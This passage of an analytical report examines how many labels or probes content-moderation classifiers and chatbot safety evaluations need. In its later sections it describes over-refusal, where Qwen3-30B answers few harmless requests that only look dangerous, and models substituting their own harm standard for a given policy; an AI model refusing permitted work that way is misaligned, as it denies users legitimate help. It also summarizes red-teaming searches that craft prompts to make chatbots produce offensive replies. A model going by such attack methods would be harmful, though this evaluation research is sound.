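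Werner and colleagues count pretraining as semi-supervised learning, so their result agrees with the abuse experiments that pretraining matters more than the choice of queries. The sizes of the gains are hard to compare. Werner and colleagues classified photographs, requested labels 500 at a time, and averaged accuracy over budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 labels. Their classes were also equally or nearly equally common, so uncertainty sampling had no rare class to rebalance. Their gain of 1 to 4% is therefore better evidence about a balanced pool than about one with 5% abuse.

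Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok experiment fits this explanation. A language model had already removed comments unrelated to immigration, and about a fifth of the rest were hostile to immigrants. With 530 human labels, uncertainty-based choice scored 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than random choice, depending on the classifier. Hakimi and colleagues found no strategy that reliably beat random choice, and they suggest that the filter had already provided most of the benefit of choosing which comments to label.

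Published results on active learning often conflict. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025), Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues ran experiments over a grid of 4.6 million combinations of datasets, classifiers, batch sizes and other settings. They conclude that two studies with different settings will agree only by chance. A 2013 study they review found that choosing examples at random beat most strategies in 89% of its experiments.

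### What a simulation leaves out

Kirk and colleagues chose their batch size and number of starting examples by testing several values in simulation. A team that pays for its labels gets one attempt, so it can't compare settings this way. With batches of 100 or 500 instead of 50, the learner needed 150 to 1,100 more labels, at least as many as it saved by choosing its queries.

The simulation also starts with 5,000 test labels. A real team has to label a random sample of comments to find out whether it has reached its target. If 5% of comments are abusive, a random sample of 500 includes about 25 abusive ones. An estimate of recall from 25 comments can be off by 20 percentage points, so testing the classifier can take more labels than training it.

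Uncertain comments can also take longer to judge. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) points out that simulations treat every item as equally quick to label, although items that are hard for the classifier are often hard for people too. In *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of animal photographs with recorded labeling times, people did take almost a second longer on average to label photographs that uncertainty sampling had picked. If chosen comments took 50% longer than random ones, labeling 220 of them would take as long as labeling 330 random ones, and most or all of the saving on the 5% Wikipedia pool would disappear.

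The simulated reviewer also never makes a mistake, because the stored label counts as the truth. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaced stored labels with answers from real crowdworkers on three datasets (news articles, consumer complaints and film plots). The workers' average accuracy ranged from 56 to 79%. No method of choosing queries was best on all three datasets, but methods that asked several people about the same item tended to do better than those that looked for the single best worker.

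Teams often keep their labels longer than their classifier, and labels that suited one model may not suit the next. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) found that a new model trained on labels chosen by another model didn't consistently do better than one trained on random labels. Results with pretrained models are more encouraging. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested 72 combinations of dataset, query method, and old and new model. The transferred labels beat random ones in 40 cases and did worse in 17. With the first 500 labels of each run left out, they did better in 56 cases and worse in 5. Reuse is therefore riskiest for small sets of labels, such as the 170 to 300 behind the striking results on abuse.

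Margatina and Aletras also argue that simulations may understate the benefits of active learning, so these omissions do not necessarily all favor it. Researchers can run simulations only on datasets that somebody has already selected and labeled. The Wikipedia and Twitter datasets, for example, drew partly on banned users and keyword searches, whereas an unfiltered pool would contain far less abuse.

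### Language models as annotators

Since 2022, language models have made labels so cheap that a team may not need to choose which items to label. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label about 25,000 comments for $28 and trained four small classifiers on those labels. Three of the four scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher than when trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and the fourth scored 2.2 points lower. People labeled the test comments, so training on GPT-5.2's labels brought three of the classifiers closer to the human boundary than training on the human labels did.

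The wording of the question made a large difference. GPT-5.2 flagged 30% of the comments when asked directly whether they were hostile to immigrants. When it was asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed them negatively, it flagged 22%, almost exactly the human rate.

Other researchers use active learning to reduce how many labels they need from the language model. In *LLM on a Budget*, Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) go through the pool in random order and select each text with a probability that depends on how uncertain the small classifier is about it. They needed up to 80% fewer labels than when choosing texts at random. At GPT-5.2's price of a tenth of a cent per label, that would save about $800 on a pool of a million texts, but only $22 on the TikTok comments. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026)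 reports a 50% reduction on imbalanced data with noisy labels. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) finds that labels from a single language model often aren't good enough, and that combining several models gives results comparable to human labels.

Cheap labels from a language model can make later human review less effective. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on human labels had a confidence above 90% in 2 to 14% of their mistakes. For classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels, the share was 11 to 30%. If a team sends reviewers only the comments the classifier is uncertain about, the reviewers won't see these mistakes.

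## Moderation systems at OpenAI and Google

A team can catch some of a classifier's confident mistakes by including random items among its queries. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this while building the classifier behind its Moderation API, which flags sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.

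### From traffic to labels and back

Some of these harms are very rare in OpenAI's traffic. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so 10,000 random labels would turn up about four examples of self-harm and two of threats. To find more, OpenAI repeated the following loop:

1. Draw a large random sample of traffic and mask personal information.
2. Score every item with the latest classifier, which gives a separate probability for each of eight categories of harm.
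3. Choose items to label by three rules at once. Some are random, some are random picks from the items that score above a threshold in a category, and some are the items that score closest to 0.5, as in least-confidence sampling.
4. Reweight the chosen items by their metadata, giving each group a weight proportional to the square root of its size. A group of 900 and a group of 100 would get weights of 30 and 10, which raises the smaller group's share from 10% to 25%.
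5. Have annotators label the result, add it to the training data and retrain.

Markov and colleagues compared this selection method with random sampling. Both learners started from 6,000 labeled examples of public data. In each of three rounds, each learner scored 500,000 items of traffic and received labels for about 2,000 of them.

| Category | Share of random items | Share of chosen items |
|---|---|---|
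| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |

The chosen items contained 10 to 22 times as many harmful examples as random items, depending on the category. At these rates, 6,000 chosen items include about 40 hateful threats, compared with about two in 6,000 random items. The classifier also improved more in every category when trained on the chosen items.

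The experiment didn't measure how many labels each learner needed to reach a given error, and finding 22 times as many examples doesn't mean needing 22 times fewer labels. It also tested the rules only as a mixture, so it doesn't show whether the uncertain items or the high-scoring ones helped more. The scores for the rarest harms may also be unreliable, because the validation set had about 5,500 items of traffic, and a random sample of that size would contain only one or two hateful threats.

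Two of the three rules depend on the classifier's existing scores. If it scores a new kind of harm near zero, annotators will see that harm only among the random items. If a third of each batch of 2,000 is random and the new harm makes up one item in 10,000, an example would turn up about once every 15 rounds. OpenAI also used other sources of examples. It used the language model GPT-3 to generate fictional posts about self-harm to start training the first classifier, and staff tried to find each new version's weaknesses before its release.

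Even with good selection, the finished system used far more labels than the few hundred used in the experiments on abusive comments. Markov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. With about 90,000 public examples, the classifier scored 0.42 on hate and 0.06 on self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised these scores to 0.55 and 0.09. Adding 60,000 labeled items from OpenAI's own traffic raised them to 0.84 and 0.62.

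### Auditing the annotators

OpenAI had auditors recheck some of the labels. Random checks would have revealed little, because an annotator who never reports a rare harm still agrees with the auditor on nearly every item.

For each category, the auditors instead judged ten random items that annotators had labeled harmful and ten that the classifier considered more than 50% likely to be harmful. The first ten show where annotators labeled harmless items as harmful, and the other ten help show where they missed harm. OpenAI then calculated the annotators' F1, treating the auditors' labels as correct. Covering all eight categories takes 160 extra judgments per audit.

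To find mistakes in the training data, OpenAI split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to predict the labels in the other half. Auditors checked a random sample of the items whose predicted and existing labels differed. If more than 30% of the existing labels in the sample were wrong, annotators relabeled all the items with differing labels. Regular meetings about ambiguous cases also led to clearer instructions, which reduce disagreement without needing more people to label the same item.

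### Pairs of similar ads with opposite labels

Google's advertising team has reported a much lower label count. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method for finding ads that break policy, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of Google's ad traffic. It works as follows:

1. Give a language model a description of the unwanted content and have it label a large collection of ads.
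2. Cluster the ads it labeled clickbait, and separately cluster those it labeled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confusing the two.
3. In each overlap, find the pairs of ads that are closest together but have opposite labels. If there are too many to review, favor pairs that cover more of the collection.
4. Have experts judge these ads. Set aside a random part of their answers for testing, and use the rest to fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
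5. Repeat with the new model until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until its agreement stops improving.

Two neighboring ads with opposite labels lie on either side of the model's boundary, like the two endpoints left at the end of a binary search. The experts' answers show whether their own boundary also runs between them.

Krause and Chang don't assume that any label is the true one, because even policy experts disagree about some ads. They measure agreement between two raters by Cohen's kappa, defined as

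κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree. The chance level pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged items at random, at their usual rate.

Suppose two experts judge 100 ads. Both flag 30, both accept 50, and each flags 10 that the other accepts, so they agree on 80%. Since each flags 40% of the ads, by chance alone they would both flag 16% and both accept 36%, agreeing on 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58. If each expert instead flags five ads, with none in common, they agree on 90%. But they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero.

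The experiments tested two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model on two policy tasks, one harder than the other. For comparison, Krause and Chang fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task. The table gives each rater's or model's agreement with the experts, in kappa.

| | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
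| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

For the larger model, a few hundred expert labels improved agreement by 55 to 65% compared with 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model did about equally badly with either set. No model reached the experts' level, so each run stopped when agreement leveled off.

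Krause and Chang report training sets of 250 to 450 ads, a reduction of about 220- to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold reduction in their title refers to larger models in production, for which they give no agreement scores. Experts also reviewed the test ads, which brings the total to about 650 ads for the simpler task and 400 for the harder one. If two experts judged each ad, that makes about 1,300 and 800 queries. At the five cents per judgment that crowdworkers received for TikTok comments, 100,000 crowd labels would cost $5,000, so the expert labels for the simpler task would be cheaper only if each judgment cost less than about $4.

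### What the Google comparison isolates

The two training sets differed in who labeled the ads, which ads they labeled, and what share were harmful (about 5% of the crowd-labeled ads and about 40% of the expert-labeled ones). The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from pairing similar ads.

A useful test would have experts label 400 ads, half of which the language model had labeled clickbait and half benign, chosen without clustering or pairing. Labeling 400 random ads would not be useful, because at most about four would be clickbait. Having crowdworkers label the ads the method selected would show how much the experts matter.

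A model that copied the crowdworkers perfectly would score 0.59 and 0.41, slightly more than the larger model achieved with expert labels. The crowd's mistakes therefore don't fully explain why the crowd-trained model reached only 0.36 and 0.23. The choice of ads probably mattered too, since most of the 100,000 were benign and many were presumably easy. But good selection may not be enough, because Krause and Chang found that they needed labels with a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably.

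The test ads also favor the new method because they come from the same selection process as the expert-labeled training ads. The scores therefore measure agreement on borderline cases, not on ordinary traffic. The test sets are small, and with 150 ads, kappa can be off by about 0.15 in either direction, which is as large as the gain on the harder task.

Like least-confidence sampling, this method can miss harm that the model confidently accepts. If the model labels a whole type of clickbait benign, those ads may form a cluster that doesn't overlap any cluster labeled clickbait. The experts then never see those ads, even in testing, so agreement between the model and the experts can level off while the model still accepts all of them.

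### Searching near known offensive ads

*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Google system that starts from harmful examples people have already found. The system looks for ads that become offensive when shown for a particular search, such as an ad for a "night out dress" shown to someone looking for a graduation dress for an eight-year-old.

Google links ads that have similar images or landing pages, then spreads the label "offensive" from human-labeled ads along the links. Ads that score high enough are starting points for finding borderline pairs of searches and ads. People labeled several thousand of these pairs, and Google used the labels to train a large "teacher" model. The teacher then labeled millions more to train a small "student" model fast enough to check live traffic.

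In a live test, the student reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with an older classifier at the same false-alarm rate. The older classifier was a simpler model trained only on human labels, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the search method either. Another Gemini model judged the outcome. Kumar and colleagues had checked that model against experts on difficult cases, and when the two disagreed, a panel sided with the model more often. The search can find new wordings of a known kind of offensive ad, but not an offensive ad with no links to a known one.

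### Definitions that change during labeling

All the counts so far assume that the boundary stays fixed while the learner looks for it. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) study people who work out what they mean by a concept as they label. The user starts with a short description, such as "healthy food", and a language model suggests what it might include and exclude. The system then shows groups of images that are borderline in one respect, such as salads with creamy dressing. The user labels them and explains the choices. The language model writes several revised definitions, and the system keeps the one that best reproduces all the labels so far.

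Wang and colleagues don't select images by the classifier's uncertainty. Their classifier is a language model prompted with the definition, and such models' confidence often doesn't match what people find ambiguous.

Nine people without moderation experience took part in 18 sessions. Each used the method for one concept and searched for borderline images by hand for another. For images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment, the method raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.59, while manual searching raised it from 0.43 to 0.51. For healthy food, the method raised it from 0.48 to 0.58, and manual searching lowered it from 0.82 to 0.79. With four or five people in each group, these differences are only suggestive. Classifiers working from the initial description of healthy food matched one group's labels much better than the other's, which shows how much personal definitions varied.

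Nobody defined the same concept twice, because the first session would already have settled where that person drew the line. Labeling borderline items partly creates the boundary of such a concept, and the answers may depend on which items come first. Early labels can also become wrong. The system scores new definitions on all labels so far, so any label the user would now reverse counts against the definition they now want.

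Policy changes make a company's stored labels obsolete in the same way. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, 10,000 of which change labels when the policy changes. A classifier that matched the old policy perfectly would be wrong on 20% of the 50,000 posts under the new one. If half of a classifier's training labels dated from before the change, the labels on the affected posts would look like an even split among annotators, even though nobody disagreed about either policy.

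If the boundary moves, the team needs a number of queries per month instead of a single total. Suppose policy revisions change the correct label for 0.1% of replies each month, and the team tolerates 1% error. A classifier that starts with 0.5% error could exceed the limit after five months. Relocating a cut-off to within 0.5% takes eight queries, or fewer than two a month. For the nine-score rule with d = 10, the passive benchmark is about 2,600 labels, or 520 a month. The team can reduce these figures by reusing old labels if it knows which replies a revision affects.

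Lu and colleagues built a system that stores labeled precedents. It finds the 16 most similar to a new post and sets the post's label by a vote among those that are similar enough. When the policy changes, moderators edit the stored labels instead of retraining the model. Precision and recall reached about 87% and 90% in the best risk categories. But the library held 40,000 cases, so a change that affected a fifth of them would require 8,000 edits.

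### Classifiers that take the policy as input

A classifier trained on labeled examples has to infer the policy from them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable language models that instead take the written policy and the item to judge as input, and output a verdict with their reasoning. A team can change the rules by editing the policy text.

The team then needs no training labels of its own. The policy and the model together effectively determine a single candidate boundary, so the team has no hypothesis class to search and uses human labels mainly to test that boundary.

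Human judgments also went into building this kind of model. OpenAI trained an internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching experts' verdicts. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a smaller policy-based classifier whose makers collected or generated about 54 million training samples. So much of the labeling work moves from the team that writes a policy to the company that builds the model.

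OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that both models had an F1 of 83% on the public test set from the 2022 moderation project. When they applied several policies to the same item, they got every verdict right only 44 to 46% of the time. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Safety Reasoner is also slow and expensive to run, so in areas such as self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers like those in its Moderation API to select items for it to review. Those classifiers still need training labels, and any items they miss are not passed to Safety Reasoner.

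A model may also apply its own standard of harm instead of the policy it is given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 images, nearly all of which some policies allow and others forbid. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, had an F1 of 71 but scored only 51 on a measure of whether it correctly changed its verdict when the policy changed. Song and colleagues also trained a small model on pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image. It had an F1 of 77 and scored 72 on the second measure. The test predates the current frontier models, which may do better.

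To build their dataset, Song and colleagues had three models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. A program then applied each policy's rules to these facts. Unlike a verdict, a recorded fact stays valid when the policy changes, although a new rule may depend on a fact the models did not record.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used human labels only for testing. Two of them independently judged each of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled disagreements. On 1,000 random posts, the best model had an F1 of 0.60 with Bluesky's written policy and 0.59 with about 100 examples, mostly past moderation decisions. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Shieldstral flagged a third of the random posts and scored only 0.13, although its makers report an F1 of 0.91 on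 their own test with detailed policies.

As with abusive comments, testing takes many labels. Only about 27 of the random posts were harmful, so even after at least 2,000 human judgments, the best model's recall of 67% could be off by about 18 percentage points. The labels are also least reliable on the hardest posts. The two annotators' kappa was 0.81 over the whole collection, but when two authors judged which of two models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27.

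A policy-based classifier could greatly shorten the search for the 100 replies on hiding an eating disorder. OpenAI has published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, including one on harmful body ideals and behaviors. Suppose the team runs the model with such a policy on all million replies, and it flags 700, including 70 in the pocket. A reviewer who checks the flagged replies in random order will find a harmful one after about ten queries, and at most 39 more will locate the pocket's edges. Without the model, the search took about 6,140 queries. If the model flags none of the 100, the team will have to search the pool as before.

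## Probing a language model near its own boundary

A moderation system judges existing text, but a team that wants to learn which prompts lead a chatbot to produce harmful replies has to generate the replies first. Each prompt it tests takes one run of the chatbot and one judgment. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* describes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method that looks for prompts a particular model handles acceptably about half the time.

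The method uses the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each language model has an ability a, each prompt has a difficulty b, and the probability that the model handles the prompt acceptably (its pass rate) is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The probability p that a model passes a prompt is 50% when its ability equals the prompt's difficulty and 73% when its ability is one unit higher. After n runs on prompts with pass rate p, the standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). Reducing it to 0.1 takes 400 runs on prompts that the model passes half the time, about 2,100 on prompts it passes 95% of the time, and about 10,000 at 99%. A benchmark that a model almost always passes therefore requires many more runs to measure the model's ability precisely. For example, Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on the science benchmark GPQA, but their scores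 differed by more than 20 points on a harder version.

The method covers four behaviors: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look dangerous, following constraints such as word limits, and keeping to a correct fact when the user insists on a wrong one.

### A bandit search for borderline prompts

Each test prompt combines a base request with up to three modifiers that make it harder to handle. For example, a request to write a product description might get a limit of 80 to 120 words and a list of required keywords. The harmful set has 875 base requests and 397 modifiers. These give about nine billion combinations with exactly three modifiers, before excluding incompatible ones, so the search has to learn which parts are worth trying.

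This is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between promising machines and untested ones. Here each base request is a machine. Its payout depends on p̂, the share of runs that the model handled acceptably:

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|.

A prompt scores 1 if the model passes it half the time, 0.4 if the model passes it 80% of the time, and 0 if the model always or never passes it.

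The search picks base requests by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each request's average reward, draws one random value from every distribution, and tries the request with the highest draw. Requests that have earned low rewards are seldom chosen, but a request with few trials has a wide distribution, so it is still chosen sometimes. Every request starts with an expected reward of 0.3. If the model passes the first prompt built from a request 45% of the time, the reward is 0.9 and the expected reward rises to 0.6. A reward of zero lowers it to 0.15.

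Each round of the search works as follows:

1. Pick a base request by Thompson sampling.
2. Pick how many modifiers to add, from none to three, and choose them by Thompson sampling too.
3. Combine the parts into a prompt, and skip it if the search has already tried that combination.
4. Run the model on the prompt 14 times. If the pass rate is outside a rough band, usually 30 to 70%, give no reward and drop the prompt. Lean toward more modifiers if it was too easy and fewer if it was too hard.
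5. Otherwise, run the model 26 more times. Keep the prompt if the pass rate over all 40 runs is in a narrower band, usually 40 to 60%.

The search stops when it has 50 boundary prompts, when 200 rounds in a row produce no new one, or after 1,000 rounds. Finding 50 prompts for one model and one behavior therefore takes between 2,000 and 40,000 runs.

### Why random outputs multiply the count

A reviewer who judges a fixed reply gives it a label. A judgment of one run gives only a single draw from the prompt's pass rate, so the team needs many runs to learn what it would call one label. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed rate can stray from the true one after n independent runs:

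P( |p̂ − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting t to 0.1 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/0.02, or about 185 runs. With 40 runs, the same inequality guarantees only that p̂ is within 0.21 of p. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every p. For a prompt near 50%, the normal approximation requires 97 runs for a margin of 0.1, and 40 runs give a margin of 0.15. Either way, 40 runs can distinguish a prompt that the model passes half the time from one it nearly always passes, but not 50% from 60%.

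At 185 runs per prompt, 1,000 rounds would take 185,000 runs, compared with at most 40,000 at 40 runs per prompt. Stopping after 14 runs if the pass rate is outside 30 to 70% reduces the total further, but it discards about 18% of prompts whose true pass rate is exactly 50%. Conversely, a prompt with a true rate of 70% has an 11% chance of showing a rate between 40 and 60% over 40 runs. If lopsided prompts are much more common than balanced ones, a fair number of them will get into the final set.

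Putting difficulties on a common scale takes more runs than the search itself. For each behavior, the method runs each of nine reference models 40 times on each of 500 randomly composed prompts. That is 180,000 runs, of which early stopping saves about 15% on average. Once the scale exists, placing a new model on it takes at most 55 prompts, or 2,200 runs.

### What the boundary prompts show

The nine reference models have between 4 and 72 billion parameters. The search looked for 50 boundary prompts for each model and behavior, and all nine models then answered all of the prompts. If the search worked, the prompts it found for a model should have difficulties close to that model's ability, so the model's predicted pass rate on them should be near 50%. The average predicted pass rate was between 40% and 60% in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and behavior. The average furthest from 50%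 was 83%, for an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 at refusing harmful requests.

Stronger models also received harder prompts, with rank correlations between ability and difficulty of 0.90 to 0.97. But for individual prompts, predicted and observed pass rates typically differed by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 8 expected from chance alone.

These results show that the search adapts to its target, but not that it reduces the number of runs needed. The paper's baseline is a set of prompts whose average pass rate over the nine models is near one half. The average difficulty of the boundary prompts varied 20 to 55 times as much from model to model as the average difficulty of the baseline prompts did between repeated samples. Any method that matched prompts to models would pass this test, however many runs it used.

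The paper doesn't compare the bandit with random search on the same budget, but its calibration data allow a rough guess. Of the 500 randomly composed prompts for each behavior, 6 to 23% had an average pass rate between 40 and 60%. If a single model's pass rates were spread similarly, random search would find 50 boundary prompts in about 220 to 830 rounds, within the limit of 1,000. The bandit should help more with a model far from the average, because most random prompts would be too easy or too hard for that model.

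Measuring several behaviors on calibrated scales also reveals trade-offs that a benchmark of harmful requests alone would miss. Of the nine models, Qwen3-30B was the best at refusing harmful requests and the worst at answering harmless ones that look dangerous. Its estimated abilities imply that it would refuse about 80% of harmful requests that an average reference model refuses half the time, but answer only about 21% of harmless requests that an average model answers half the time.

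The scale was also tested on five new models. For models within the range of the reference panel, a short adaptive test came within 0.02 to 0.44 units of the estimate from the full set of prompts, depending on the behavior. Outside that range, the gap was 0.68 to 1.48 units. The bandit search is meant to close this gap by supplying harder or easier prompts, but the paper leaves those results to a later version.

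A 50% pass rate is also an odd target for safety testing. A prompt that produces harm in one run out of 100 may matter a great deal to a company with millions of users, but its reward is at most 0.02, and the search would almost certainly drop it after 14 runs. On the Rasch scale, such a prompt is 4.6 units easier than one at 50%. That is about twice the gap between the reference models that are best and worst at refusing harmful requests, so extrapolating from the boundary prompts to these rarer failures would be risky.

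### Searching for failures instead

Earlier work on efficient probing looked for prompts that make a model fail, not for borderline ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, searched large pools of prompts for ones that made a chatbot say something offensive, as judged by an automated classifier. Their method predicts each untested prompt's classifier score, with a margin of uncertainty, from the scores of similar tested prompts. It then picks the prompts with the highest expected improvement, minus a penalty for wording that resembles failures it has already found. A second version also edits the prompts it picks.

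The table gives the share of 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot, that produced an offensive reply.

| Pool of prompts | Random | Search within the pool | Search with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 1.1% | 4.3% | 44.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 41.3% |
| Generated by the model OPT | 4.2% | 11.4% | 70.8% |
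| Adversarial dialogues | 25.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% |

In the first pool, random choice found about 160 failures, and the search with edits found about 7,800. Searching within the pool helped most there, where failures were rarest, and least among the adversarial dialogues, where a quarter of randomly chosen prompts caused failures. The method also beat random choice on two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, with a limit of 5,000 queries, and on GPT-3, with a limit of 10,000.

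Some of this gain is available without adaptive search. In the OPT pool, querying the 20,000 prompts that the classifier rated most offensive produced failures 41.5% of the time, far more often than the basic search within the pool. Giving the search those ratings raised its rate to 52.5%. The ratings require one classifier run per prompt in the pool, but no queries to the chatbot. Failures on prompts that look harmless are harder to find. After Lee and colleagues removed the offensive prompts from the Bloom pool, the best version of their search found failures in 15.6% of queries instead of 41.2%.

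They ran each prompt once, whereas Dynamic Boundary Evaluation runs it up to 40 times. Both choices make sense for their purposes. Suppose a team has a budget of B runs, gives each prompt n of them, and every prompt fails with probability p. The expected number of prompts on which it sees a failure is

(B/n) · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ),

which is largest at n = 1. With 40,000 runs and p = 1%, that is 400 prompts at one run each and about 330 at 40 runs each. If only 1% of prompts can fail, but those fail half the time, the counts are 200 and 10. Repeating runs is therefore wasteful for finding failures, and necessary for measuring how often a given prompt fails.

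Later systems also learned from earlier probes. One of them, h4rm3l (2025), uses a bandit to assemble prompts from parts and rewards it for failures. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* describes h4rm3l as the method most similar to its own search, which changes the reward to favor borderline prompts.

### Whether more probes mean wider coverage

Companies also ask people to look for failures, a practice called red-teaming. A red-teamer resembles the person who answers a Search request, but what red-teamers look for depends on their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly", in a 2022 exercise at Anthropic, to a named risk with its own list of subcategories.

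To measure the effect, they rewrote each of five real sets of instructions to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged the replies, so the success rates depend on its standard of harm.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Other differences between the instruction templates could explain part of these gaps, since there were only five templates and each property applied to a whole template. The evidence on the level of detail in the named risk is better, because the researchers varied it deliberately. Naming a more specific risk lowered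 success from 19.2% to 15.3% for harms to autonomy, but raised it from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm.

Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. These factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. A report that one model is slightly safer than another could therefore reflect a difference in what the red-teamers were asked to find.

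A success rate doesn't measure coverage, however, and 22,500 attacks on three kinds of harm provide little evidence about a fourth. Suppose an instruction leads red-teamers to try a certain kind of harm once in 10,000 probes. A thousand probes then have about a 10% chance of including it. If a different instruction raises the frequency to one in 100, a thousand probes will almost certainly include it. The original instruction would need 100 times as many probes to do as well. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision. Their attackers were all AI systems, so the size of the effect on human red-teamers remains unknown.

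Lee and colleagues measured variety by how much the failures overlapped in wording. Their searches found more failures than random choice did, and those failures overlapped no more. But failures with different wording can still involve the same kind of harm, so this is only weak evidence of wider coverage.

### Which assumptions of the theory fail

The label counts for pools of replies are calculated for a fixed population of items, and ε is a fraction of that population. Prompts have no fixed population, because anyone can write a new one. If a team used logged user prompts, ε would have its usual meaning, but the prompts in these searches are composed and don't come from users. Fifty boundary prompts therefore can't be used to estimate how often users get harmful replies.

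The search also changes the distribution of prompts being tested. BlenderBot failed on 0.8% of random prompts from the Bloom pool and on 39.1% of the prompts that the search chose and edited, and neither figure is its failure rate in use. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation is an extreme case. Every model fails about half of the prompts found for it, however safe it is, so only the difficulty of those prompts distinguishes one model from another.

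The search returns a list of points near the boundary, and its bandit learns which base requests and modifiers tend to produce borderline prompts, but neither provides a rule for labeling new prompts. Even if the boundary were a plane through the origin in a 768-dimensional embedding, determining it would take 767 linearly independent points exactly on it, and the search stops at 50 approximate ones.

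Finally, the theory assumes that the boundary stays still, but companies keep updating their models. If an update raises a model's ability by one unit, the pass rate on its old boundary prompts rises from 50% to 73%. The team can still use the prompts' difficulties, which come from reference models that don't change, and can place the new version on the scale with at most 2,200 runs. This works if the update improves the model evenly. An update aimed at one topic, such as the one OpenAI made for mental-health conversations, can make some prompts much easier for the model and leave others as they were. A single ability score would average over the two groups, and building a separate scale for each topic in the same way would take up to another 180,000 runs.

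## Certifying what was not probed

Boundary prompts can't show how often users will get a harmful reply, but when the probing stops, someone at the company has to state how much harm may remain. As with the small pocket of harm, achieving a low error is easier than verifying it. The most direct way to verify it is with random probes, which require no assumptions about the boundary.

### The rule of three

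Suppose the chatbot fails on an unknown share p of user requests. The team draws n requests at random from its logs, runs the chatbot on each, and finds no harmful reply. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If p were higher than 3/n, a clean result would therefore have less than a 5% chance, so with 95% confidence

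p ≤ 3/n.

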